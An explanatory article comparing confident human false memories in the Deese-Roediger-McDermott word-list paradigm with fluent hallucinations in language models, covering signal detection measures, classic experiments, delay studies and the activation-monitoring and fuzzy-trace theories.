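# Confident false memories in people and fluent hallucinations in language models

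## What are false memories and hallucinations, and why compare them?

A false memory is a sincere report of something that did not happen or that nobody presented to the person. A hallucination, as AI researchers use the word, is a fluent statement from a language model that is false or unsupported. The two errors can look alike because both may be close in meaning to the right answer and may come without any sign of doubt.

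When people hear a list of fifteen related words, such as *bed*, *rest*, *tired*, *dream* and *snore*, and are asked a little later which words were on it, many will say that *sleep* was, even though it wasn't. Psychologists call this a DRM list, after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott, and call the absent word that connects the others the critical lure. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), a study of language models, uses as its baseline human results in which people accepted critical lures 70% of the time.

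Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested language models on pairs of scientists with very similar careers. For each pair, they wrote a short biography that roughly fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. The model had to choose between the two names. They ran 2,925 of these questions on GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2, each at two levels of reasoning effort. On one question, the right answer was the biochemist Jennifer Doudna and the wrong option was Frances Arnold, another Nobel laureate in chemistry. All eight configurations got it wrong. An associative error is a hallucination that, like this one, names a strong associate or near neighbour of the right answer.

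### How psychologists test memory

Noba's textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* uses the standard terms "episodic memory" for memory of events in one's life and "semantic memory" for memory of facts about the world. To remember an event, a person must encode the information, store it and later retrieve it. A failure at any of these steps can cause forgetting or a false memory. The *sleep* list tests episodic memory. Everyone taking the test knows what sleep is and that it goes with beds, but people misremember whether the word was on one particular list a few minutes earlier.

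Researchers test this in two main ways. In a recall test, people produce the words themselves. In a recognition test, they see a word and say whether it is old (on the list) or new.

A recognition test yields two numbers. The hit rate is the share of studied words a person calls "old", and the false-alarm rate is the share of unstudied words the person calls "old". Neither means much alone, since someone who says "old" to everything has a perfect hit rate. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell old from new, from bias, which is how readily the person says "old". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, describe each test word as producing some degree of familiarity, with the person answering "old" when it exceeds a cut-off called the criterion.

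In their worked example, the familiarity of new words averages 0 and that of studied words averages 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The criterion sits at 0.5. That gives a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. To get from the rates back to sensitivity, one converts each rate to a z score (the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve below it) and subtracts:

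d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.9332) − z(0.3085) = 1.50 − (−0.50) = 2.00

A d′ of 0 means that the person cannot tell old from new at all.

We can add a critical lure to the example and assume, for illustration, that its familiarity averages 1.5, much closer to the average for the studied words than to the average for the other new ones. The table shows the share of each type of word that the person would call old under the original criterion and under a stricter one.

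| Criterion | Studied words | Critical lure | Unrelated new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 84% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 69% | 50% | 7% |

The stricter criterion removes most false alarms to unrelated words, and the d′ between studied and unrelated words stays at 2.00. People still accept the lure half the time. Its d′ against the studied words is only 0.5 in both rows, so a person who tries to reject it by being more cautious will also reject many true memories.

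The formula assumes that both kinds of familiarity follow normal curves with equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov doubt that the spread is equal in many tasks. Distinguishing sensitivity from bias is still useful in practice. Hypnosis, one of their examples, sometimes increases the number of things people recall, but it also increases the number of false ones. Measuring sensitivity and bias separately shows whether memory improved or people only became more willing to report things they were unsure of.

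Researchers can also ask for a confidence rating instead of a yes or no. They then use each rating level in turn as the criterion, which gives a pair of hit and false-alarm rates for each level. Plotting the pairs gives a curve, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen studied word gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one. An area of 0.5 means guessing, and 1 means perfect separation of studied words from new ones. A d′ of 2.00 corresponds to an area of 0.92. AI researchers use the same area, which they call AUROC, to score how well a confidence measure separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

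### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If a surname takes two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.9, the surname has a probability of 0.72. The procedure doesn't check the name against a record.

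The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. Further training then turns this "base" model into an assistant. The research paper behind that summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), gives a statistical account that traces the errors to fitting a distribution of text. It puts less weight on the word-by-word procedure, noting that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

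When a model answers, it can draw on its parametric knowledge and its context. Parametric knowledge is whatever it can answer from its trained weights. The context is the text it can read while answering, including the prompt and the conversation so far. Hu and colleagues tested their scientist questions with and without the relevant facts in the context. When the prompt gave only the two scientists' names, the models had to rely on their weights for everything else, and error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across the eight configurations. When the prompt included both scientists' full profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight configurations made no errors.

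Missing knowledge explains only part of the names-only errors. The researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist, such as whether Albert Einstein received the Nobel Prize in Physics and whether Edward Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at low reasoning effort had answered both of these questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it made the wrong choice. Yes-or-no questions are easy to get right by luck, so the true share of errors made despite knowing both facts is probably somewhat lower, but luck is unlikely to account for all of it.

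The difference between weights and context complicates any comparison with people. A person taking the *sleep* test has to remember a list they heard earlier, while a model with the same list in its prompt can still read every word. A model answering from its weights is doing something more like answering a quiz question, which is closer to semantic memory than to the episodic memory (memory of a particular occasion) that DRM lists test.

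Confidence also needs two terms. Model certainty is a score for how strongly a model favours an answer, computed from token probabilities or from how well repeated answers agree. Stated confidence is what a person or a model reports in words or numbers. The two can differ, and fluent wording is a poor guide to either. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told it to respond only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, since he was born in autumn. Each reply looks like a fact on its own, but a check for agreement would show that the model was guessing.

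Certainty is useful when it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers given with 80% certainty are right. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker noted that OpenAI's technical report shows a well-calibrated base model, and that later training reduced both hallucination and calibration. A score that works on a base model may therefore work less well on the assistant that people use.

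"Hallucination" is an imprecise term for these language model errors, which Kalai and colleagues say differ fundamentally from human perceptual hallucinations. They also distinguish errors that contradict the prompt from errors that contradict the training data or the outside world. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3, it contradicted the spelling in the prompt, whereas the Doudna error contradicts facts about the world.

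Not every hallucination is associative, either. A model that wrongly gives Adam Kalai's birthday as 15 June has answered with a date, but that date has no special tie to him. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) reports that 80.9% of 13,960 hallucinated answers plausibly fit the role in question, such as an occupation when the question asked for one. An answer can fit the role without being closely related to the true answer, so this figure is not a count of associative errors.

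A model can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini abstained on 1% of questions and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model has slightly higher accuracy, but accuracy alone is misleading, much like a hit rate without a false-alarm rate, because it does not measure how readily a model answers when it should not.

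### The three claims

*The Price of Meaning* (2026) argues that false memories and hallucinations have a common root. It claims that any memory that organises items by meaning will produce false recall of critical lures, which are unstudied words very close in meaning to the studied ones. The evidence includes a test of a vector database, which stores texts as lists of numbers so that those with similar meanings lie close together. The database accepted 58% of critical lures at a setting where it accepted no unrelated words, compared with about 55% for people. Language models accepted none, which the paper attributes to explicit reasoning. This exception complicates the comparison between people and language models, and studies disagree about whether the models show the human effect. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its model results as highly consistent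 with it, while *Strong Memory, Weak Control* found that larger models were nearly perfect at rejecting the lures.

The statement "hallucinations are like false memories" combines three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

**The cause claim** is that strong associations produce both errors. For people, researchers can test it by varying how strongly the list words bring the lure to mind and counting how often people falsely remember it. The equivalent claim for models is that they give a wrong answer because training tied it more strongly than the right answer to something in the question. Hu and colleagues build a formal theory on this idea, but they could not inspect the companies' training data, so they never measured the associations that the theory relies on. A rival explanation is that the model lacks the fact and fills the gap with a plausible guess. Such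 a guess will often be close to the truth, and the output will look just like an associative error.

**The confidence claim** is that false memories and hallucinations both come with high confidence, so confidence checks miss them. But a check can still work when confidence in wrong answers is high, provided that confidence in right ones is higher. In the scientist test, stated confidence was usually lower for wrong answers than for right ones, though it was often high for both. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the two averages were nearly identical, so a check on stated confidence would have done little to separate wrong answers from right ones. Studies of people mostly rely on the confidence people report, while a model's certainty can also be computed from its token probabilities. If one of these measures fails to flag errors, the other may still work.

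**The remedy claim** is that what reduces one error will reduce the other. Some remedies can't be tested on both. Putting the profiles into the prompt nearly eliminated the scientist errors, but giving people the word list during the test would turn it into a reading test. Other remedies, such as a warning about the trap, are easy to try on both, but a shared success would be weak evidence for a shared cause. A warning can lower false alarms just by making a person or a model more reluctant to say "old", as in the second row of the table above, and this reluctance reduces false alarms whatever their cause.

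## How confidently do people remember words they never saw?

Most of what psychologists know about confidence in false memories comes from a procedure that James Deese published in 1959. Deese wanted to predict which wrong words people would produce when they recalled a list. He wrote 36 lists of twelve words, each made up of the most common associates of one word that was not on the list. For *needle* he used *thread*, *pin*, *eye*, *sewing*, *sharp*, *point*, *pricked*, *thimble*, *haystack*, *pain*, *hurt* and *injection*. Fifty undergraduates heard lists like this and tried to recall each one immediately. They recalled the absent word up to 44% of the time, depending on the list.

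Few researchers followed up Deese's work. When Roediger and McDermott revived the procedure in *Creating False Memories* (1995), they could find only 14 citations of his article since 1969. Their paper had been cited more than 2,450 times by January 2021. The memory researcher Endel Tulving suggested the name "DRM", according to Roediger, Watson and colleagues.

### The two experiments of 1995

Roediger and McDermott's first experiment used six lists, nearly all of them among Deese's most effective. The participants were 36 students in a class on human memory at Rice University. Roediger read each list aloud at about one word every 1.5 seconds, and the students then had two and a half minutes to write down what they remembered. He told them not to guess and to write a word only if they were reasonably confident it had been on the list.

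The students recalled 65% of the list words. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. All other wrong words combined appeared for only 14% of the lists. When students wrote down the lure, it was among the last fifth of their words 63% of the time and among the first fifth only 2% of the time.

After all six lists and a short break, the students took a recognition test of 42 words. They rated each word from 1 (sure it was new) to 4 (sure it was old), and Roediger and McDermott counted a rating of 3 or 4 as judging the word old.

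| Type of word | Rated 3 or 4 ("old") | Rated 4 ("sure old") | Rated 1 ("sure new") |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 86% | 75% | 5% |
| Critical lure | 84% | 58% | 8% |
| Weakly related, not on the list | 21% | near 0% | 44% |
| Unrelated, not on the list | 2% | near 0% | 80% |

The students accepted the lures almost as often as the words they had heard and confidently rejected only 8% of them, even though an 86% hit rate with 2% false alarms to unrelated words would normally count as excellent memory. They were a little more confident about the words they had heard, giving the top rating, "sure", to 87% of the list words they called old and 69% of the lures they called old. Trusting only the "sure" answers would therefore discard some false memories but keep more than two-thirds of them.

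This experiment had two weaknesses as a measure of false recognition. The lists were unusually strong, and the students had already tried to recall every one of them, so many of them had already written down the lure before they saw it on the recognition test. Roediger and McDermott's second experiment used 24 lists of fifteen words, and the students tried to recall the words after only some of the lists. The recognition test also included words from lists the students had not heard, to check whether words like *chair* and *sleep* attract false alarms whatever people have studied.

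False recall rose to 55%. On the later recognition test, students called the lures old about as often as the words they had heard. They were more likely to accept both a list's words and its lure if they had recalled the list first, so recalling a list evidently strengthens the false memory along with the true ones.

Other researchers have repeated the result many times. In *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*, Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) cite versions of the test in languages including Spanish, French, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. They note that the effect returns when people retake the test, so knowing about the procedure does not remove it.

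### Remembering and merely knowing

A person can be sure that a word was on a list without recalling anything about hearing it. To distinguish this from recalling the moment itself, Roediger and McDermott used a method that Tulving introduced in 1985. Whenever people say a word was on the list, they also say whether they "remember" or "know" it. They answer "remember" if they can relive something of the moment, such as what the word brought to mind, which words were next to it or how the voice sounded, and "know" if they are confident the word was there but can't bring back the moment.

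Roediger and McDermott expected students to give the lures mostly "know" judgements, because the related words would make the lures feel familiar but students would have no experience of them to recall. Instead, students said they remembered as many as 72% of the lures they called old.

Later results are less extreme. Miller and Wolford (1999), in *The Role of Criterion Shift in False Memory*, repeated the second experiment with 24 students at Dartmouth College and some extra conditions. The students called 81% of the absent lures old, saying they remembered 44% and just knew 37%. They called 88% of the list words they had heard old and said they remembered 72%. So "remember" judgements made up a little over half of the acceptances for lures and about four-fifths for list words. This difference doesn't help determine whether a student had heard any single word, since students often gave "remember"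 judgements to both lures and list words.

People also supply details about words they never heard. Payne and colleagues (1996) found that participants confidently attributed the lure to a source, such as the speaker they thought had read it out. These details seem thinner than those of real memories, however. Neuschatz and colleagues (2001) gave people a questionnaire about each word they recognised, asking what it had sounded like, where in the list it came and how they had reacted to it. People reported more perceptual detail for words they had heard than for lures. This difference remained after 48 hours, when "remember" judgements no longer distinguished the two. Questions about specific details may therefore be a better way to identify false memories than asking people whether they remember a word.

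### What survives a delay

*The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) reviews 40 articles that tested people after intervals ranging from a few seconds to two months. False memories start almost at once. In one experiment, people saw just four related words and, three or four seconds later, falsely recognised the lure, a related word they had not seen.

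Memory for the list words then fades quickly, and in recall tests the lure usually lasts better. Toglia and colleagues (1999) tested recall immediately, after one week and after three weeks. People recalled fewer list words over time but about as many lures. They also became less confident in the list words they recalled, while their confidence in the lures held steady. A confident memory from weeks ago may therefore not be reliable.

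In several studies, after as little as a day or two, people recalled a larger share of the lures than of the words they had heard. Seamon and colleagues (2002) found that recall of lures dropped steeply between two weeks and two months, but at two months it was still higher than recall of list words.

Results from recognition tests are less consistent. Payne and colleagues found that recognition of lures was stable over 24 hours while recognition of list words fell. Lampinen and Schwartz (2000), however, found that both declined at a similar rate over 48 hours once they corrected for a general tendency to say "old". Coburn and colleagues suspect that differences in method explain much of the disagreement. The studies varied in the number of lists, the length of the test and whether people had recalled the words beforehand, which by itself makes a false memory more durable.

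The effect also appears with material other than word lists. In one experiment, participants watched a simulated television programme that included advertisements for several brands of the same product, such as beer. A week later, false memories of an advertisement for a brand that had not appeared were more common, and so were claims to remember it. The rate of claims to remember the advertised brands did not change.

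The largest single test of a delay is *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on Deese-Roediger-McDermott false memory* (Mak, O'Hagan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers committed to their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, as a registered report requires. They had 488 people aged 18 to 25 study twenty lists of eight words online. Half then had ten minutes to type every word they could remember. The rest did the same about twelve hours later, after either a night's sleep or a day awake.

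People tested immediately recalled an average of 22.8 of the 160 list words (14%), while those tested after twelve hours recalled 15.4 (10%). Both groups recalled an average of about 2.6 of the 20 lures (13%). After twelve hours, people were therefore more likely to recall a typical lure than a typical list word.

It is much less clear whether sleep itself matters. People who slept recalled 2.73 lures and people who stayed awake recalled 2.51, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference became barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) once Mak and colleagues adjusted for the other wrong words people wrote, since sleepers wrote fewer of them. A second analysis, also planned in advance, favoured no difference by about 500 to 1. That method is known to lean towards the simpler answer, but the evidence that sleep affects how many lures people recall is weak either way. Sleepers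 did recall more of the real list words, 17.3 against 13.4.

### Some lists hardly work

The 13% in the sleep study is far below the 40% and 55% found in 1995. The sleep study used shorter lists, and people had to recall all twenty lists at the end instead of one at a time. In earlier norms for the same themes, 65% of people falsely recalled *window*, 61% *sleep* and 35% *foot*.

These lists are among the more effective ones. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott (1999), in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists built to produce the illusion and found large differences between them. People falsely recognised the lure 27% of the time for the weakest list and 84% for the strongest. In a later set of 55 lists the range was 11% to 84%, and almost nobody recalls certain lures. Deese had already found that how often people falsely remember a lure depends heavily on how readily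 the list words bring it to mind, as the next section discusses. Any reported rate of false memory therefore depends as much on the choice of lists as on human memory, and the 84% in Roediger and McDermott's first experiment is close to the highest rate such lists produce.

### Are people guessing, or just being lenient?

Simple guessing does not explain these results. Roediger and McDermott's students were told not to guess, and they rarely wrote down any wrong word except the lure. People also don't tend to accept the lures when they haven't heard the related lists. Miller and Wolford's recognition test included lures and other words from lists that a student had never heard, and students called only 11% of these words old.

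Miller and Wolford raised the more serious objection that students may accept a word they have no particular memory of hearing. A student who hears *bed*, *rest* and *tired* notices the theme. When *sleep* appears on the test, the student may reason that it fits and accept it on weaker evidence than usual. In signal detection theory, this is called lowering the criterion for that word.

To test this, Miller and Wolford added lists of unrelated words and lists that included the lure. They could then calculate a hit rate and a false-alarm rate for each type of word.

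| Type of word | Called old: heard | Called old: not heard | "Remembered": heard | "Remembered": not heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical lures | 97% | 81% | 80% | 44% |
| Related words | 88% | 36% | 72% | 14% |
| Unrelated words | 60% | 11% | 44% | 3% |

Absent lures score noticeably lower than lures that people had heard, especially on "remember" judgements, so it is wrong to say that people remember an absent lure just as if it had been on the list. Roediger and McDermott found almost no difference, but they compared absent lures with other words that people had heard.

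Miller and Wolford concluded that most of the false memories came from a lax criterion for lures, meaning that people were readier to say "old" to them. Sensitivity, measured with a variant of d′ that allows for unequal spread, was similar for all three types of word, at 1.37 for lures, 1.63 for related words and 1.34 for unrelated ones. The criterion was very different, at −1.19 for lures, −0.35 for related words and 0.42 for unrelated ones, where a lower number is laxer.

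The trouble is that these numbers fit another explanation equally well. Suppose that hearing the list makes the lure feel much more familiar, whether or not it was on the list, and that people apply one criterion to every word. The lure will then pass the criterion more often in both cases, which is the same pattern. Using the z scores from the previous section, and assuming equal spread for simplicity, we can calculate how far apart absent lures and absent unrelated words are:

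z(0.81) − z(0.11) = 0.88 − (−1.23) ≈ 2.1

Measured relative to the criterion, the familiarity of an absent lure is about 2.1 standard deviations higher than that of an absent unrelated word. Either the lure's familiarity rose by that much, the criterion fell by that much, or a smaller change in each adds up to the difference. Hit and false-alarm rates can't distinguish these possibilities, because they only measure familiarity relative to the criterion.

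Most of the other evidence suggests that leniency is not the full explanation. In free recall, people aren't shown a word that fits the theme, so they have to come up with it themselves. The students in Miller and Wolford's own experiments recalled absent lures 27% of the time in one experiment and 42% in the other. They still had to decide whether to write the word down, and since lures tend to come late, some may have relaxed their standards towards the end. But leniency alone does not explain why that particular word came to mind.

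The "remember" judgements are also hard to explain this way. Students claimed to remember 44% of the absent lures, the same share as for the unrelated words they had really heard. They had been told to answer "know" or "new" if their only reason for accepting a word like *sleep* was that it fit the theme. People may be lenient about the word "remember" too, but that would be harder to call a deliberate strategy.

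Gallo, Roediger and McDermott (2001) tested more directly whether people choose to be lenient with related words. If they do, a warning about lures just before the test should make them stricter. That warning had no effect, but a warning before the lists did reduce the errors. Miller, Guerin and Wolford (2011) showed that people can tighten their criterion when told to be wary of every related word, but their participants then also accepted fewer of the words that were on the lists.

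Leniency does not easily explain why lures persist over time either. If people became readier to say "old" as the weeks passed, they should accept more unrelated words, and their memory for list words should appear to hold up better. But list words are generally forgotten quickly. Seamon and colleagues found slightly more errors on unrelated words after two months, but recall of lures dropped steeply over the same period. Coburn and colleagues conclude that existing research does not appear to support such a criterion shift as the explanation, but they note that many studies did not include an analysis of how errors on unrelated words changed with delay.

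## Does spreading activation or stored gist create the false memory?

If people aren't just answering leniently at the test, then hearing *bed*, *rest* and *tired* must affect their memory before the test begins. Psychologists have two main theories of how. In the activation-monitoring account, the list words activate *sleep* through their associations with it, and people later mistake this activation for a memory of hearing the word. In fuzzy-trace theory, people store the meaning of the list separately from its exact words, and they falsely remember *sleep* because it fits that meaning. Which theory is right matters for the cause claim, because only the first makes associations between words the source of the error.

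### Activation and monitoring

Roediger, McDermott and their colleagues developed the activation-monitoring account from network models of long-term memory, in which every word is a node with links to related words. Toglia, Schmuller and colleagues (2022), in *Novel Approaches and Cognitive Neuroscience Perspectives on False Memory and Deception*, explain it with a list for the lure *chair*. Hearing *table* activates its node, and activation spreads along the links to other words. A strong link, such as the one between *table* and *chair*, carries more activation than a weak one, such as the one between *bench* and *chair*. *Sit*, *couch*, *desk* and *stool* also activate *chair*. By the end of the list, *chair* may be as active as the words the person heard.

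Sometimes the lure comes consciously to mind and the person rehearses it along with the real words. At other times it may become active without the person noticing. Roediger and colleagues thought both probably happen.

Monitoring means working out whether an active word came from the list or from one's own thoughts. *The modality effect in false recognition* (2022) describes two points at which it can prevent an error. During the list, a person may think of *chair*, notice that nobody has said it, and remember this later. During the test, a person may accept a word only if they remember something distinctive about it, such as how it sounded. A false memory occurs when both checks fail and the person takes the word's activation as a sign that they heard it.

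The account therefore has one process that causes errors and another that prevents them, and Coane and colleagues cite evidence for each. People still form false memories when they divide their attention during the list, which suggests that activation spreads automatically. People with better working memory make fewer of these errors, as one would expect if monitoring takes effort.

### Adding up one list

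ACT-R, a general computer model of human cognition, expresses activation as an equation. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* gives it in this form:

A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji, where S_ji = S − ln(fan_j)

A_i is the activation of memory i, here the word *sleep*. B_i is its base level, which is higher for a word that has come to mind often and recently. W_j is the attention given to cue j, and S_ji is the strength of the link from that cue to the memory. S is the maximum strength, and fan_j is the number of memories linked to the cue. The more memories a cue is linked to, the less it activates each one. For example, if S is 2, each link has a strength of 1.31 when the cue is linked to two memories and 0.21 when it is linked to six.

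For words, researchers can measure the links more directly. They give people a word, ask for the first other word that comes to mind, and count how many name the lure. The result is the list word's backward associative strength. The strength in the other direction, from the lure to the list word, is its forward associative strength. *Exploration in Free Word Association Networks* (2013) puts free-association strengths into the ACT-R equation in place of S_ji, and we can do the same for the *sleep* list. These are the published backward strengths that Roediger, Watson and colleagues used in 2001:

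*bed* 0.638 + *rest* 0.475 + *awake* 0.618 + *tired* 0.493 + *dream* 0.247 + *wake* 0.304 + *snooze* 0.520 + *blanket* 0.024 + *doze* 0.682 + *slumber* 0.514 + *snore* 0.439 + *nap* 0.730 + *peace* 0.000 + *yawn* 0.235 + *drowsy* 0.551 = 6.47

If fifteen people each responded to a different word from the *sleep* list, we would expect six or seven of them to say *sleep*. For the *bitter* list, the expected number saying *bitter* is only 0.16. *Bitter* makes 44% of people think of *sweet*, but *sweet* makes only 2% think of *bitter*.

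ACT-R then converts activation into a probability of retrieval, using a threshold τ and a noise level s:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

Suppose that every list word gets a weight of 1, the lure's base level is 0, τ is 6 and s is 1.5. These values are invented, chosen to roughly match the recall rates for *sleep* and *bitter*. The table compares the predictions with how often people recalled each lure.

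| Lure | Summed backward strength | Predicted false recall (illustrative) | Observed false recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *sleep* | 6.47 | 58% | 61% |
| *king* | 3.45 | 15% | 10% |
| *window* | 2.76 | 10% | 65% |
| *bitter* | 0.16 | 2% | 1% |

The prediction for *window* is badly wrong, and changing τ or s would not fix it, because the *king* list has the higher total. As long as the two lures have the same base level, the formula will always predict more false recall for *king* than for *window*. Backward strength explains a lot, but these two lists must differ in something else.

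### Why some lists work better than others

Roediger, Watson and colleagues compared 55 lists on seven properties to find out which ones influence false memory. Three were the lure's length, how common it is and how concrete it is. The other four were backward strength, forward strength, the number of associations among the list words, and how well people recalled the list words.

Backward strength was the best predictor of false recall, with a correlation of 0.73. Deese had found a correlation of 0.87 with his own lists in 1959. Together the seven properties explained 68% of the variation between lists. The researchers calculated that no set of predictors could explain more than 81%, because false recall rates are not perfectly reliable.

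True recall was the only other property that clearly contributed on its own. The better people recalled a list's real words, the less often they recalled its lure (a correlation of −0.43). Roediger and colleagues suggested that well-remembered words come with details that the lure lacks, which makes monitoring easier. The correlation also counts against the idea that people produce the lure because recalling the real words brings it to mind. If that were the main cause, lists with better true recall should have more false recall.

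Forward strength had almost no relation to false recall. Miller and Wolford's leniency explanation predicts that links from the lure to the list words should matter most, because seeing *sleep* at the test has to remind people of *bed* and *rest*. The 55 lists were a poor test of this prediction, since researchers had built them all from the lure's strongest associates and their forward strengths were similar. Beato and Arndt (2021), in *Questioning the Role of Forward Associative Strength in False Memories*, tested it properly by varying forward strength while controlling backward strength. False recognition did not differ between lists with strong and weak forward strength, but it again correlated strongly with backward strength.

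This supports the view that the error begins while people are hearing the list, but it doesn't prove that activation is responsible, because words that bring *sleep* to mind also tend to be similar to it in meaning.

### Verbatim traces and gist traces

Fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed, starts from that similarity in meaning. It holds that people store two traces of an experience in parallel. The verbatim trace keeps surface detail, such as the word *tired* in a particular voice. The gist trace keeps the meaning, for example that the words were about sleeping. Both traces can support a memory of a word on the list. A lure was not on the list, so it has no verbatim trace, and a false memory of it must come from gist.

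Verbatim traces can also prevent errors. A person who sees *sleepy* on the test may reject it after recalling that the word on the list was *tired*. Psychologists call this recollection rejection. The reasoning is weak here, since a list could easily contain both words. In one study that Coburn and colleagues review, participants thought aloud during a recognition test and most often rejected lures by recollection rejection. With other new words, they more often reasoned that they would have remembered hearing them. Participants used both strategies less after 48 hours, which fits the theory's assumption that verbatim traces fade faster than gist.

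Gist has no perceptual detail, so fuzzy-trace theory must explain why people say they remember hearing the lure. Huff, Bodner and Gretz (2020), in *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm*, call this experience of consciously remembering a word that came from one's own mind "phantom recollection". One explanation within fuzzy-trace theory is that details from the verbatim traces of real words, such as their sound or the speaker's voice, become attached to the gist, especially once those traces are no longer fully accessible. In the activation-monitoring account, the details come from when the lure was active during the list, particularly if the person thought of it and rehearsed it.

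If borrowed details are the cause, false memories should feel more like true ones as verbatim traces fade. Coburn and colleagues conclude that research has not yet shown this definitively. The 48-hour results of Neuschatz and colleagues fit this prediction for "remember" judgements but not for perceptual details.

For years fuzzy-trace theory also lacked a separate measure of gist, as Roediger and colleagues pointed out in 2001. People falsely recalled *sweet* 54% of the time and *bitter* 1%. A fuzzy-trace theorist could attribute this difference to a stronger gist in the *sweet* list, but could not test that explanation independently. Measuring gist by the false memories themselves would be circular, and measuring it by backward strength would make the explanation the same as the activation-monitoring one.

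### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each theory predicts for six kinds of experiment. Some predictions are loose because each theory has one process that raises errors and another that lowers them.

| Change to the experiment | Activation-monitoring | Fuzzy-trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer delay | No firm prediction | Lures outlast list words | Usually true for recall, mixed for recognition |
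| More associates on the list | More errors | More errors | More errors |
| More time per word | Errors rise with activation, then fall with better monitoring | Errors fall as verbatim traces improve | Errors rise, then fall |
| More shared meaning, same backward strength | No change | More errors | More errors |
| Two separate meanings, same backward strength | No change | Fewer errors | Mostly no change |
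| Only indirect links to the lure | Some errors | Few or no errors | False recognition but very little false recall |

Thapar and McDermott tested people immediately, after two days and after seven days in *False recall and false recognition induced by presentation of associated words* (2001). False memory declined less than true memory did, which they considered consistent with both source monitoring and fuzzy-trace explanations. A list that activates its lure fifteen times might well leave a stronger memory of the lure than of any single list word.

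The duration of activation is a harder problem for the activation-monitoring account. Researchers can measure activation by how quickly people recognise the lure as a real word. In one study, the list words had a detectable effect on this speed for only about 35 seconds, although another study still found faster responses after ten minutes. Both periods are far too short to explain false memories that last for weeks, so the activation must leave some lasting trace, such as a memory of having thought of the word. Fuzzy-trace theory has more difficulty with very short delays, because false recognition begins within seconds, when verbatim traces should still be fresh.

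In two experiments reported in *Associative Processes in False Recall and False Recognition*, Robinson and Roediger varied how many associates of the lure each list contained. False recall rose steadily with the number of associates, as both theories predict. In the second experiment, they kept the lists the same length by adding unrelated filler words. The fillers reduced recall of the studied words but did not affect false recall of the lure, so false recall seems to depend on the total associative strength of the list, not the average.

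In the standard ACT-R equation, the cues share a fixed amount of attention, so fillers would take some of it away from the associates and the lure would receive less activation. This result fits better if each word gets full attention as it arrives and the effects are added up, as in the calculation above. Fuzzy-trace theory can also accommodate the result if people extract a theme from the related words and ignore the rest.

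McDermott and Watson (2001), in *The rise and fall of false recall*, presented lists of 16 words for as little as 20 milliseconds per word. Ballardini, Yamashita and Wallace (2008), in *Presentation duration and false recall for semantic and phonological associates*, found that false recall rose between 20 and 250 milliseconds per word and then fell, while true recall increased with longer exposure. Activation-monitoring explains the rise and fall in false recall if activation builds up quickly and monitoring needs more time. Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the fall to better verbatim traces, and could explain the rise with the added assumption that people need a moment to grasp the theme.

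**Category lists.** The words in a list of fruits share a clear meaning, but they may not often bring the lure to mind. Early studies found fewer false memories with category lists than with associative lists, but the category lists also had lower backward strength. Coane and colleagues therefore built pairs of lists with equal backward strength. For the lure *dog*, one list used words such as *bone* and *bark*, and the other used similar animals, such as *cat* and *wolf*. The lists of similar things produced more false memories in both recall and recognition.

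That difference favours fuzzy-trace theory, because association alone can't explain it. But the theory doesn't explain all the details. A stronger gist should make the missing word easier to guess, yet people found it harder to guess for the *cat* and *wolf* type of list. The difference also appeared with six-word lists and an immediate test. When people identified the lure correctly, the two types of list produced equal numbers of false alarms, so part of the effect may come from monitoring.

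**Lists without a single theme.** Hutchison and Balota used lures with two meanings. A list for *fall* could include *stumble* and *trip* as well as *autumn* and *leaves*. Such a list should produce two weaker gists, but it caused as many false memories as an ordinary list with the same backward strength. Huff and Hutchison used lists such as *faucet*, *yacht* and *pool*. These words are associated with *water*, *boat* and *swim*, which are associated with the lure *river*. People could rarely guess the lure and did not falsely recall it, but they falsely recognised it on a later test. Spreading activation explains this result much better than gist does.

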